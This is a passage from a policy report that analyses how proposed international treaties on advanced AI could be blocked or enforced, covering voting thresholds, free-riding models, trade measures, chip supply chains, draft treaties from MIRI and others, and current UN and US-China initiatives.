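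Britain and Spain were far stronger than the thirteen states, but the constitution did not need their cooperation. The new federal government could tax imports and raise an army whether or not London approved. A charter to prevent dangerous AI would not work in the same way if the countries most able to build such AI stayed outside. Rhode Island, the last holdout, had less than 2 per cent of the American population. The United States has a far larger share of the world's advanced computing power, and no group of countries surrounds it or could cut off its trade as easily.

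It is also unclear whom the charter would bind. If it bound only the states that ratified it, as in 1787, the United States and China could ignore it, as they ignore the treaty banning nuclear weapons. Guerreschi and Savio's wording, "binding if ratified by 65% of the participant states", could also mean that the charter would bind the other 35 per cent, as in Switzerland, but the law of treaties would not allow that without their consent. States could consent in advance, when they entered the assembly, but few parliaments would promise to accept a charter before it was written.

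The procedure has some precedent, since willing states made the landmine and nuclear bans among themselves. A constituent assembly would go further by creating a body with continuing power to make rules. That would help keep the rules up to date, but a powerful state would need much more trust to accept such a body than to accept a fixed list of duties.

### Weighted voting as a compromise

Giving powerful states more votes is the usual way to make majority rule acceptable to them. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), which its author calls a rough research note, reports that about 20 per cent of international organisations after the Second World War used weighted voting, 45 per cent used majorities of equal votes, and 35 per cent used unanimity. Weighting is most common in development banks and commodity agreements, where money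 paid in or goods traded provide an obvious basis for allocating votes. It makes powerful states more willing to join, but it gives weaker ones less protection and seems to lower compliance.

A member's share of the votes also matters less than the threshold for a decision. The International Monetary Fund requires 85 per cent of the votes to amend its charter. The United States has about 16.5 per cent, so it is the only member that can block an amendment by itself.

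If population and GDP counted equally in an AI assembly that every state attended, the United States would have about 15 per cent of the votes, China about 17 and India about 11. The effect of these shares would depend on the majority required:

| Votes needed | Can the United States or China block alone? | Can the two block together? |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | No | No; they have 32% and need more than 35% |
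| 75% | No | Yes |
| 85% | Yes, though the United States only barely | Yes |

With a 65 per cent threshold, the two countries that lead in AI could be outvoted even if they voted together, and it is hard to see why either would attend. At 85 per cent, each would have a veto, as in the Security Council. That might still be better than consensus, because nearly two hundred other governments would no longer have one. Counting computing power instead of population would suit the United States much better but would be harder for China and India to accept.

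The United States could have built a satellite communications system by itself in the 1960s, but it chose to share one through Intelsat, partly for the publicity. Under the interim rules, important decisions needed the American votes plus 12.5 per cent from other members, which in practice meant some European support. After 60 days without a decision, the extra share fell to 8.5 per cent, which the Americans could reach without Europe. The United States therefore gave up some control but kept its veto, and other members could delay its proposals more easily than they could defeat them.

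ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, is closer to the AI case because its members include the United States, China and Russia. The European Union has about 45 per cent of the votes and most other members have about 10 per cent each. But many important decisions, including those on the budget and new members, need unanimity. Rivals have been willing to share a technology under weighted voting, but they kept their vetoes over what they cared about most.

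### A short convention during a pause

The philosopher William MacAskill has proposed a convention that would leave most of the power with the United States. He described it in *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion*, a note published in January 2026 by the research organisation Forethought, and does not plan to take the idea further. He uses "intelligence explosion" to mean a period in which AI enormously speeds up technological development, including the development of AI itself.

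The plan has these steps:

1. Experts agree on signs that an intelligence explosion is beginning, such as scores on technical tests and levels of investment. A panel decides when the world has reached that point.
2. The United States, which has promised this in advance, pauses the development of its most advanced AI for one month.
3. During that month, it hosts a convention. Other countries can send delegates if they verifiably pause too and do not try to steal American models.
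4. The delegates draft a series of treaties on matters such as limits on AI, new weapons, resources in space and the rights of digital beings.

Other countries would give their views, but the United States would probably make the final decisions. MacAskill considered giving other countries more power and concluded that this would make the plan much less politically feasible. He compares the arrangement to the UN Charter, which he says was almost entirely an American text.

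MacAskill expects the objection that a country in the lead has no reason to stop. He replies that the United States would lose little by pausing if its lead were longer than a month, and that a pause would make rivals less likely to steal models, interrupt supplies of equipment or attack. Political leaders might also be nervous about changes that could remove them from power. These points are reasonable, but they depend on the size of the lead. MacAskill accepts that a government only a few weeks ahead would give up its advantage by pausing.

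Timing poses other problems too. If progress were extremely fast, the delegates might arrive too late, and if it were slow, ordinary diplomacy could do the job. One commenter on the note worried that governments might wait for an explosion that never came and neglect dangers that built up gradually. MacAskill thinks the best alternative is to start regulating now. He prefers to wait partly because better AI could help the delegates think and the danger would be more obvious by then.

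A month is very short, but it might be enough to finish texts that others had prepared. The Philadelphia convention took nearly four months, while the 2017 conference on banning nuclear weapons needed only about four weeks of meetings. Ratification would be harder, since the US Senate could take years to approve a single treaty. Unless governments agreed to apply the new treaties provisionally, the pause would end before any of them became binding, and the United States could resume development whatever the convention had decided.

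## States that stay outside: free riding, trade measures and supply chains

A conference cannot make a state join its treaty, whatever voting rule it uses. A state may stay out because it dislikes the terms. It may also approve of the treaty but stay out because it can benefit from other states' restraint without restraining itself. Economists call this free riding. The threat of a trade ban helped bring Rhode Island into the American union in 1790, and some modern treaties use trade in a similar way.

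### How many states will join

*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998) models how many identical states will join a treaty when nobody can force them to. In the simplest version, a state that restrains itself loses c and gives every state, including itself, a benefit b. Because b is smaller than c, no state gains from its own restraint. But if there are N states and bN is greater than c, every state is better off when all restrain themselves.

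The states that join decide together whether to carry out the treaty. If there are k members, each gets bk − c if they carry it out and nothing if they don't, so they carry it out only if k is greater than c/b. The stable membership is the smallest whole number above c/b, however many states there are in total.

Suppose restraint has a cost of 10 for each of 100 states, and each act of restraint gives every state a benefit of 3. Then c/b is 3.33 and four states join. Each member gets 4 × 3 − 10 = 2, while each outsider gets 12. No member leaves, because the other three would then get 9 − 10 = −1 each and abandon the treaty, leaving everyone with nothing. An outsider stays out because joining would reduce its payoff from 12 to 5. If all 100 took part, each would get 290.

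The table keeps the cost at 10 and changes only the benefit.

| Benefit to every state from one state's restraint | States that join, out of 100 | Gain to each state if all 100 joined |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 290 |
| 1 | 11 | 90 |
| 0.3 | 34 | 20 |
| 0.11 | 91 | 1 |

Barrett concludes that nearly all states will join a treaty and cooperate fully only when the total gain from doing so is small.

Requiring all 100 ratifications would not solve this. Under that rule, any state that stayed out would stop the treaty from taking effect and lose its own benefit. But if 99 states had ratified, each could get 287 by going ahead without the last one, so they would have good reason to drop the requirement. The last state can foresee this and safely stay out. The states that ratified the nuclear test ban have never dropped their 44-state rule, but those states don't test nuclear weapons either, so the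 holdouts get most of the benefit anyway.

Barrett also tries assuming that states always keep their treaty promises. This assumption does not change the number that join in the model, because a threat strong enough to stop a member from leaving is also strong enough to stop it from cheating. The difficulty is therefore getting states to join.

In the model, all states are alike, but in practice a very large state gets more of the benefit of its own restraint and so has more reason to act. Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, also object that economists came to expect small coalitions from a few special examples. Under other assumptions about costs, a stable coalition can be large even when much is at stake. The table's exact numbers therefore matter less than the reason for them, which is that a treaty's success makes staying outside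 more attractive.

### When one defector is enough

Barrett's model suits problems where each state's effort adds to the total. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, so if the states that produce 90 per cent of emissions cut them, the world gets roughly nine tenths of the benefit it would get if every state did. Eradicating a disease is instead a weakest-link problem, in which the least successful participant determines the result. In 2003, leaders in northern Nigeria halted polio vaccination, and the virus later spread to about twenty countries that had been free of it.

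States have less reason to free ride when the benefit depends on all of them taking part. Suppose eradication costs each of 100 states 10, and each gets a benefit of 25 only if all of them take part. A state that expects the other 99 to do their share gets 15 by joining and nothing by refusing, so it has no reason to free ride. It may still hold back if it doubts that all the others will take part. A treaty can help by assuring each state that the others will do their share. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) finds that self-enforcing arrangements are possible for a milder kind of weakest-link problem, in which the lowest effort matters most but the others also count.

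The hard case is a state whose benefit is smaller than its cost of taking part. If one state's benefit were only 4, it would lose 6 by taking part, and it could in practice veto the whole project. The other 99 would together gain 1,485, so they could easily pay it 6, though it might demand much more.

People disagree about which kind of problem advanced AI is, largely because they worry about different dangers. The harm from AI-assisted fraud or hacking probably grows with how many systems are in use and how capable they are, so restraint by most countries would help even if a few refused. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people at almost everything, could be a disaster for everyone if a single developer lost control of it. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, starts from this second danger.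 Eva B, its co-author, writes there that middle powers have an interest in preventing any actor, "including superpowers", from building such a system.

They also disagree about how quickly a defector could catch up. Partial restraint would be worth a good deal if the leading developers were ten years ahead, because their pause would give safety research ten years even if the others never stopped, but very little if they were only six months ahead.

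Others see AI mainly as a source of power that countries should try to share in. Forethought's *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* predicts that American companies will develop superintelligence and suggests that allies keep supplying chips to the United States in return for access to its best AI. On this view, states are in a race for power, and a state gains more by refusing to join a treaty when the others hold back, because it can then overtake them. Neither model captures this difficulty. In Barrett's, a state saves the same amount by refusing no matter what the others do.

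### The Montreal Protocol's trade ban and fund

The Montreal Protocol's two-thirds vote on adjustments binds only states that have joined, so its drafters needed another way to deal with outsiders. They wrote trade rules, which were later amended and appear in UNEP's *Article 4*. Parties had to ban imports of the main ozone-depleting chemicals from non-parties starting in January 1990, and exports to them starting in January 1993. Parties also agreed to list products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and to ban imports of those products from non-parties. They had to discourage exports to non-parties of the technology for making the chemicals.

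Parties may trade with a non-party if a meeting of the parties finds that the non-party fully complies with the controls and has submitted data to show it. A state can therefore avoid the ban without joining the treaty. A party that has not accepted the controls on a particular chemical also counts as a non-party for that chemical, which gives it a reason to ratify later amendments.

The ban made membership more attractive as more countries joined, because each new member left outsiders with one fewer country to trade with. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, describe this as a tipping point, because a state does better outside until membership reaches a certain number, after which it does better inside. They cite research by the economist Ulrich Wagner, who found that early ratifications caused later ones. State of the Planet (2019),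 a Columbia University news site, contrasts this with the Paris Agreement, under which each country has a reason to do less whatever the others do.

The threat was also believable because carrying it out helped the members. Without a ban, factories could have moved to non-parties and sold the chemicals back to members.

The threat of trade restrictions was not enough to bring in poorer countries. China and India had large markets of their own and refused to join until richer countries agreed to help pay for substitutes. The parties set up the Multilateral Fund in 1991, and China joined the treaty that year and India the next. For 2024 to 2026, the parties agreed on a budget of just under $1 billion, the largest so far, according to IISD's *Ozone cultivates synergies to tackle environmental challenges*. New contributions supply $175.2 million a year of this, according to UNEP, and much of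 the rest is money due from earlier years.

The Montreal Protocol is a less encouraging precedent than it looks, because its trade measures and fund didn't have to overcome a refusal by the leading producers. Barrett argues that the benefits of a ban exceeded its costs by so much that every industrial country would have wanted one even if no other country had adopted it. The trade measures and the fund had to bring in poorer countries and stop production from moving to countries outside the treaty.

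### Nordhaus's climate club

Climate change is a harder problem because cutting emissions costs much more. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) proposes that a group of countries agree on a minimum domestic price for carbon and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from countries outside the group. The tariff is meant to make countries join, so it does not depend on how much carbon went into making a product.

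Nordhaus tested this with a model of 15 countries and regions, in which each joins only if it gains by doing so. He tried four carbon prices with tariffs from zero to 10 per cent:

| Carbon price per ton | Result |
|---|---|
| $12.50 or $25 | The club achieves all the possible gain with a tariff of 3% or more |
| $50 | It achieves nearly all the possible gain with a tariff of 5% or more |
| $100 | It achieves very little except with the highest tariffs, and some regions stay out even at 10% |

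With no tariff, no region joined at any carbon price. Across all the combinations with a tariff, Canada joined in 88 per cent of cases, the European Union in 83, the United States in 70, China and Russia each in 63, India in 53 and South Africa in 45. Countries that burn a lot of carbon relative to their output were the most likely to stay out.

The club fails at $100 because a higher carbon price makes membership more expensive but leaves the penalty for staying out unchanged. As members drop out, fewer countries remain to charge the tariff, which weakens the penalty. An AI treaty would have the same problem. A modest penalty might persuade a state to report accidents but not to give up its most advanced systems.

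In one of Nordhaus's examples, most of the United States' gain from joining a climate club depends on outsiders not retaliating. If all the other rich countries are in a club with a $25 carbon price and no tariff, the United States loses $8.2 billion a year by joining. With a 4 per cent tariff, it gains $44.1 billion, of which $36.7 billion is trade benefits. It gets these benefits because it would charge the tariff on countries still outside and they would not respond.

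Nordhaus assumes that governments would first amend trade law to permit the tariff and prohibit retaliation. Barrett and Dannenberg doubt that anyone would believe a promise not to retaliate, since fear of retaliation is what keeps countries from raising tariffs. American threats over the shipping emissions rules suggest this doubt is justified, at least about a great power.

The legal change would also bring back the veto, because an amendment to the World Trade Organization's ban on discriminating between members takes effect only when every member accepts it. Members can waive a rule by a three-quarters vote, but they nearly always decide by consensus. Barrett and Dannenberg describe the organisation's position on linking trade to climate policy as ambiguous, though past rulings suggest that it would treat a joint effort more favourably than one country acting alone. Nordhaus himself warns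 that the danger to the trading system could outweigh the benefits.

If outsiders can retaliate, a club works only when trade with everyone else is worth more to a state than free riding and enough states expect the others to join. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this with groups of five students in Germany. In one version, if only one of the other four players cooperated, a player got 7 points for cooperating and 16 for refusing. If all four cooperated, the player got 22 for cooperating and 13 for refusing.

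When any one player could commit the group to this game, 15 of the 19 groups that played it cooperated successfully. In a version with smaller gains from trade, fewer than half did, and groups that failed rarely recovered. Groups did better when the game began only after enough players had voted for it, and those voters were then bound to cooperate. Under this rule, the share of groups choosing the version with smaller gains rose from 40 per cent at the first vote to 75 per cent by the last, and nearly all the groups that chose it succeeded. Students playing for a few euros are a poor guide to how rival governments behave, but the experiment supports delaying trade penalties until membership passes a threshold.

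A club could also ask less of hesitant states. Iverson (2024) models a club in which an outer tier of countries can avoid tariffs by charging a fixed fraction of the inner tier's carbon price. This club achieves about a third of the efficient cut in emissions, but its inner tier is the European Union and the United States, so it would not work without American leadership.

### Who makes advanced chips

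The Institute of Directors' *How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures* argues for single-industry treaties enforced through trade, instead of large conferences that need unanimity. Advanced chips might suit such a treaty because training the most capable AI systems requires a great many of them and few countries can make them. Governments already restrict chip exports on security grounds, so trade law would probably be less of an obstacle than it is to a tariff on all goods.

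American companies design most of the leading AI chips but depend on other countries to make them. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* counts more than 50 points in the supply chain where one region has over 65 per cent of the world market. The table follows that paper's account of the main steps, except for the rare earths figure, which comes from Fortune's *Why Singapore is the only Southeast Asian country in Pax Silica* (2025).

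| Step | Where it mostly happens |
|---|---|
| Lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon | Netherlands (ASML) |
| Ultra-pure materials and other critical machinery | Japan |
| Logic chips, which do the calculations | Taiwan (TSMC) |
| Memory chips | South Korea (Samsung and SK Hynix) |
| Packaging and testing | China, Malaysia, Vietnam, the Philippines, Singapore and Mexico |
| Processing of rare earths | China (about 90%) |

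ASML's position is the strongest. It is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which can print features smaller than 7 nanometres in one exposure, according to ORF America's *Beyond ASML*. Manufacturers with older machines have to expose the same layer several times, which takes longer, costs more and causes more defects.

### What a coalition could do without the United States or China

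In principle, the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea could stop most production of the world's best AI chips. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) at Cambridge notes that ASML's machines could be used as a weapon to cut any country off from advanced chips. But chips already in data centres would keep working. If a country's stock had been doubling every year, a complete embargo would prevent the next year's doubling but leave its existing chips, and better methods would let it do more with them.

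The agreement in the LessWrong proposal would take effect once its members had 20 per cent of world GDP and 20 per cent of world population, and would restrict trade with outsiders. The European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom could meet the GDP condition alone, but they have less than a tenth of the world's people, so they would need India or several other populous countries. Neither condition guarantees that members would control any step in making chips. Requiring the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to join before the agreement took effect would provide more leverage, but would also give each of them a veto.

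Taiwan could not simply ratify an ordinary treaty, because it is not a UN member and most governments do not recognise it as a state. It belongs to the World Trade Organization as a "separate customs territory". An AI treaty could copy that arrangement, but China might then refuse to join.

The United States could also retaliate. Its export rules cover some chip-making equipment that foreign companies build with American technology, as Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* explains. Tom's Hardware's *US secures Netherlands for Pax Silica alliance in key win* describes the MATCH Act, a bill under which companies such as ASML could lose American components, software or customers for not complying with restrictions on business with China. Washington can also restrict access to AI models. In June 2026, it ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not check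 users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls.

These countries also do not seem inclined to use their position against the United States. Japan and South Korea were among the first members of Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip supply, and the Netherlands joined in 2026. Japan and South Korea also rely on American forces for their defence. *Challenges to Chokepoints* points out that nobody has properly tested how far middle powers can use such positions to influence the leading ones. It examines talks between 2022 and 2024 over ASML's sales to China, in which the United States got the Netherlands to use its leverage against China. The Dutch government then restricted exports of some older machines as well.

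China's own chip production weakens the leverage further. ASML has never been able to sell its extreme ultraviolet machines there, so a new coalition would have less to withhold. Chinese factories make AI chips for Huawei using older machines and repeated exposures. These chips cost more and are less efficient than the best foreign ones, but they do not depend on TSMC. ORF Middle East concludes from China's experience that sustained investment can get around a chokepoint. Every embargo, or threat of one, gives China another reason to invest. China can also retaliate through its hold on the supply of rare earths, which chip and magnet makers need.

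An embargo on both countries could therefore hurt the United States more than China. Suppose, with invented figures, that the United States adds 100 units of computing power a year and China adds 10, and that a coalition could stop 80 per cent of the American supply but only 20 per cent of the Chinese. The United States would then add 20 units and China 8. The embargo would slow AI development overall, but it would also cut the American advantage in new computing power from 10:1 to 2.5:1. Washington would fight such a plan, and its allies would probably not want that result either.

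Withholding chips would work much better against smaller countries outside the treaty. If the United States and China both joined, along with the countries that make the chips and the chipmaking machines, a third country would have almost nowhere to buy enough chips for an advanced AI system. Members could copy the Montreal Protocol's exemption and keep selling to non-parties that accepted inspections and observed the limits. They could also offer poorer countries computing time, much as the protocol's fund pays for substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals.

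## Proposed AI treaties and who could block each

If the United States and China both joined a treaty on AI, they could put heavy pressure on other countries to follow. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a governing council that begins with those two countries and gives each a veto. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects superintelligence to kill everyone if anyone builds it with today's methods. About two months earlier, two of MIRI's leaders had published a similar draft treaty in which a larger council decides by majority.

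No government has proposed either text. The only AI treaty that a large group of governments has finished writing is much less demanding, as are the UN's work on AI and the talks between the United States and China.

### A council of two

The MIRI agreement bans AI training runs that use more than 10^24 calculations, a limit the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 exceeded. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval, and smaller ones do not. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) has to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. The agreement also restricts research that would make AI more capable.

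A technical body would run all this under an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. The council would appoint the head of the technical body, set the budget and approve challenge inspections, which are short-notice inspections of suspected sites. It would act only by consensus, and each member could also veto any decision of the technical body. Other countries could join the council later and would get the same veto, but both founders would presumably have to agree to admit them.

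Scher and colleagues explain that powerful states, including the permanent members of the Security Council, will join only if the agreement suits their security and economic interests. Scher and colleagues also want rule changes to require as few governments as possible, so that the rules can change quickly. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could alter the training limits at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

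Article IV contains a less obvious veto. Every training run that needs approval must have written permission from an American inspector and a Chinese one, both present at the site. Either can refuse or demand changes, and the article sets no deadline and no list of acceptable reasons. A Brazilian or American company that wanted to train a modest language model would need both signatures. The permanent members of the Security Council have no comparable power over individual commercial projects. The two governments could use their veto to hold up competitors, and the US Senate seems very unlikely to let a Chinese official stop American companies' work.

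Both powers can veto technical changes, but the veto favours whichever is more relaxed about AI. As training methods improve, a fixed limit allows more and more capable systems, and either power could veto an attempt to tighten it. The ban on research is meant to slow this, but either power could also veto changes to what it covers.

Enforcement between the two founders is the weakest part. As Article III is worded, China and the United States could each block a challenge inspection of its own sites. The drafters also expect both to rely heavily on their own intelligence services, which may be enough to detect a very large hidden data centre. But a country that found one could not make the council send anyone to inspect it.

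The other 191 UN members would have no vote unless the council admitted them, although the plan depends on them. The drafters estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that someone else would catch up perhaps a couple of years into a pause by both countries. They expect most other states to join in return for security and access to AI, and propose export controls and sanctions against those that do not. Taiwan could accept inspections without becoming a party, as it already does for its nuclear plants under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

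### A council that votes

The earlier draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The draft has the same main limits on training but a very different council. Five of the council's fifteen seats belong to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and the other ten go to elected members from different regions. Each member has one vote and none has a veto.

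The council seeks consensus on technical changes for up to 24 hours, then decides by a majority of those voting. The United States and China could therefore vote together against a lower training limit and lose by 13 to 2. A challenge inspection also needs only a majority. Ten members must be present for the council to meet, so the five permanent members could block a meeting by staying away only if at least one elected member joined them.

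Some vetoes remain:

- The party under inspection has to approve the members of the inspection team. The agency would keep lists of approved inspectors, which should prevent a dispute on the day, but a government could make its list very short.
- A change to the purpose of an article or to the voting rules counts as an amendment, and If Anyone Builds It's *Article XIV* requires every party to accept it. If the council recommends the amendment, silence counts as acceptance, but a single objection within 90 days still blocks it.
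- The draft has no clause on entry into force. Under the default in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, it would take effect only once all the negotiating states had consented.

The missing clause is probably an oversight, since the drafters write that they are "not well-versed in international law". But the omission would matter more than any voting rule in the text, because although the treaty is designed so that no state can veto a decision, any state that helped negotiate it could stop it from taking effect.

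A 2023 draft treaty by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil had the opposite problem. It would have capped the computing used for advanced AI, and it needed only two ratifications to enter into force, so no single state could have blocked it. But two states with no advanced AI could have brought it into force, and it would then not have limited any of the states that had advanced AI.

The book's treaty requires no vote before enforcement. Under Article XII, any party with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence can take "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage and military strikes on data centres. It should normally try sanctions and other measures first. The council reviews the action afterwards and can respond if it was unnecessary or excessive. The other parties promise not to retaliate, and the article also applies to states outside the treaty.

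This removes the veto that Baruch worried about in 1946, since no great power could vote to protect a violator. But it would not give anyone a legal right to attack a non-party. The article appeals to the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack, and most lawyers would not count training an AI system as one. A promise not to retaliate would not reassure anybody about a strike on Chinese or American soil either. China and the United States are the states most likely to build superintelligence first, and both have nuclear weapons, which give any country that has them a practical veto over the use of force against it.

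MIRI moved from a majority to two vetoes, much as the campaigners for a constituent assembly on AI began with broad participation and ended by seeking support from Washington and Beijing. MIRI's later text is more realistic about who has to agree, but it would make it harder to act when either government does something wrong.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the European Union, adopted a convention on AI in May 2024. The convention requires parties to ensure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It does not cover national defence, and parties can exempt their national security work. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union signed it on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature.

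No large power can block the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI. It takes effect about three months after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council members, but it was not in force at the end of 2025. Many governments sign treaties like this one, then take years to finish the domestic paperwork because they see nothing urgent in them. The delay had little to do with a veto.

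The United States had no vote in the organisation but influenced the text as an observer in the drafting. It pressed for the convention to exclude private companies unless a state chose to include them. Under the final wording, each party decides whether to apply the convention's main duties to companies or address them through other measures. Companies build nearly all advanced AI, so this concession removed much of the treaty's force. In exchange, the United States signed the convention, but the Senate has not approved its ratification.

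The convention is easy to start but hard to change or extend. Amendments take effect only when every party has accepted them. A country that did not take part in the drafting, such as China, can join only if invited, and any existing party can block the invitation. This veto could keep out a state that wanted to be bound, whereas most vetoes in this report keep a rule from applying to someone who dislikes it.

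### A framework convention and a coalition of democracies

In 2024, Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, proposed a Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges. States would probably easily agree on its general aims, such as reducing global risks and sharing benefits. Protocols to the convention would follow.

The convention's rules for adopting protocols would mostly determine who could block the rest. If a two-thirds vote were enough, willing states could have a protocol on testing or incident reports within a year or two, and the United States and China could decline to join it. If protocols needed consensus, any party could block one, and the convention could stall as the talks on autonomous weapons have.

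Dario Amodei of Anthropic described a narrower coalition in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A group of democracies would secure the supply of chips, develop powerful AI quickly and slow down their adversaries. They would use the AI to gain military superiority and offer its benefits to a growing number of countries that supported them. Eventually, even their rivals would do better to accept the offer than to compete.

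China would not be a member of such a coalition, so it could not veto the coalition's decisions. The United States could block the coalition even without a formal veto, because the coalition would be pointless without American participation. The agreement would be much easier to reach than a global treaty, since most of the likely members are already allies and several coordinate their export controls.

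The objection is that the coalition leaves out China, which also has to stop if the aim is to keep anyone from building a dangerous system. A plan to gain military superiority over China gives it a strong reason not to. Scher and colleagues class Amodei's essay among plans to "race ahead while slowing opponents", and they do not expect anyone to know how to control what the winner builds. Amodei could answer that a comfortable lead would give the democracies time to be careful. That depends on the lead being large and on the members using it to slow down, which the plan does not require.

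The essay does not rule out agreements with rivals, and at the Security Council in September 2026 Amodei asked for narrow ones that every country could support. But trying to cut a rival off from chips conflicts with seeking agreements, because the rival will be harder to persuade to admit inspectors.

### The UN panel, the Global Dialogue and the November vote

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly agreed without a vote to set up two bodies on the civilian uses of AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who summarise the evidence but do not prescribe policies. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting for governments, companies and others, first took place in Geneva in July 2026.

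Neither can make rules, so a great power has very little to veto. The United States and Paraguay still voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026, but the Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2 and the panel started work. A majority can gather quite a lot of evidence over a great power's objection, although companies in that country may be less willing to share what they know.

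In late November 2026, the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, approved a resolution on AI governance that Russia had introduced. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives the result as 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions; Kommersant had reported 42 abstentions. The resolution affirms the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI in development and supports the panel and the dialogue.

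The objections were mostly about details and procedure. The United States complained that the text favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said the text departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before its main discussions had begun. Canada, Australia and New Zealand called their objections mainly procedural. Cuba supported the text because developing countries need a say in the rules, while Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no secure funding to take part in the next dialogue. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, told the state news agency RIA Novosti that the supporters wanted a digital future free of dictates from a few countries and corporations.

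So the vote is a poor measure of how many states want binding rules on AI. It also could not bind any state, because the committee only recommends a text to the full Assembly. Under the UN Charter, the Assembly's resolutions are recommendations too, apart from decisions on the UN's own affairs, such as its budget. A resolution can open treaty talks, but this one did not.

A treaty with the same support would have failed under a two-thirds rule. The text received 79 of the 136 votes cast for or against, or 58 per cent, and would have needed 91. The opponents included the United States and Japan, which are both essential to the supply of advanced chips. A majority without these countries can state a position on AI, but it has little control over how anyone develops it.

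### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China, the two governments whose agreement matters most, have begun to talk, though not about a treaty. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, he and President Trump agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for alerting each other to incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) describes the dialogue as a way to exchange views on risks and benefits. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two leaders also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

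The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The name is misleading because Trump, who dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", uses "super intelligence" for the technology in general. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the Chinese one uses "AI" where the American one uses "super intelligence". Neither statement mentions any limits.

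In a speech on 10 November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge of them. Trump and Xi were due to continue the dialogue in Shenzhen, around a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders on 18 and 19 November. However, *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that when Trump agreed to the alert channel, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

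A week after the speech, nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Each country can therefore block the arrangement by not reporting an incident. Still, the channel is roughly where Scher and colleagues would start. They see no political will yet for their full agreement, so they suggest building up to it in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building. The later stages would need both governments to want limits, and Trump's remark suggests that his does not.

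### Withdrawal as a veto

A state that fails to block a treaty, or accepts it and later changes its mind, can usually leave. If a treaty depends on two countries, a credible threat by either one to leave works much like a veto, because the other parties must satisfy that country or lose most of the treaty's effect. US presidents have repeatedly withdrawn from treaties without asking the Senate, so one person can undo a commitment that required the votes of 67 senators.

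In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examines how an AI treaty should end. He imagines that the NATO countries and China have signed a limit on training, but some weaker states have not. He surveyed nine earlier agreements and treaty systems, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, and found none with conditions under which the whole agreement would lapse once its purpose was achieved. They mainly deal with states that want to leave before then.

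He recommends a fixed period under the limits, after which a new organisation would specify when developers could safely do more. Any party could also withdraw because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. He bases the notice period on a scenario in which an outside state acquires enough chips to match the leading signatories and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, so signatories bound by the treaty for longer could fall behind.

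This reasoning addresses the threat from outsiders more than the threat the parties pose to one another. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If that gap survived under the treaty, four months' notice of an American withdrawal would be too short for China to catch up. Twelve months, the period in the treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It*, would probably be long enough. A short notice period therefore favors the leading country and may give its rival a reason not to sign.

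The book's treaty would also be very hard to leave. During the notice period, the state would have to give up all its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment, or make them permanently unusable. After that, it would still be exposed to Protective Actions. The idea is sound, because a country that left without its chips would pose little danger for the years it took to replace them, much as Finland has to rebuild its stock of landmines. But a government determined to build superintelligence would break the treaty rather than give up its data centres first. Finke thinks violations become more likely when a treaty leaves states too little freedom to change their minds. A cautious government might also refuse to join such a treaty.

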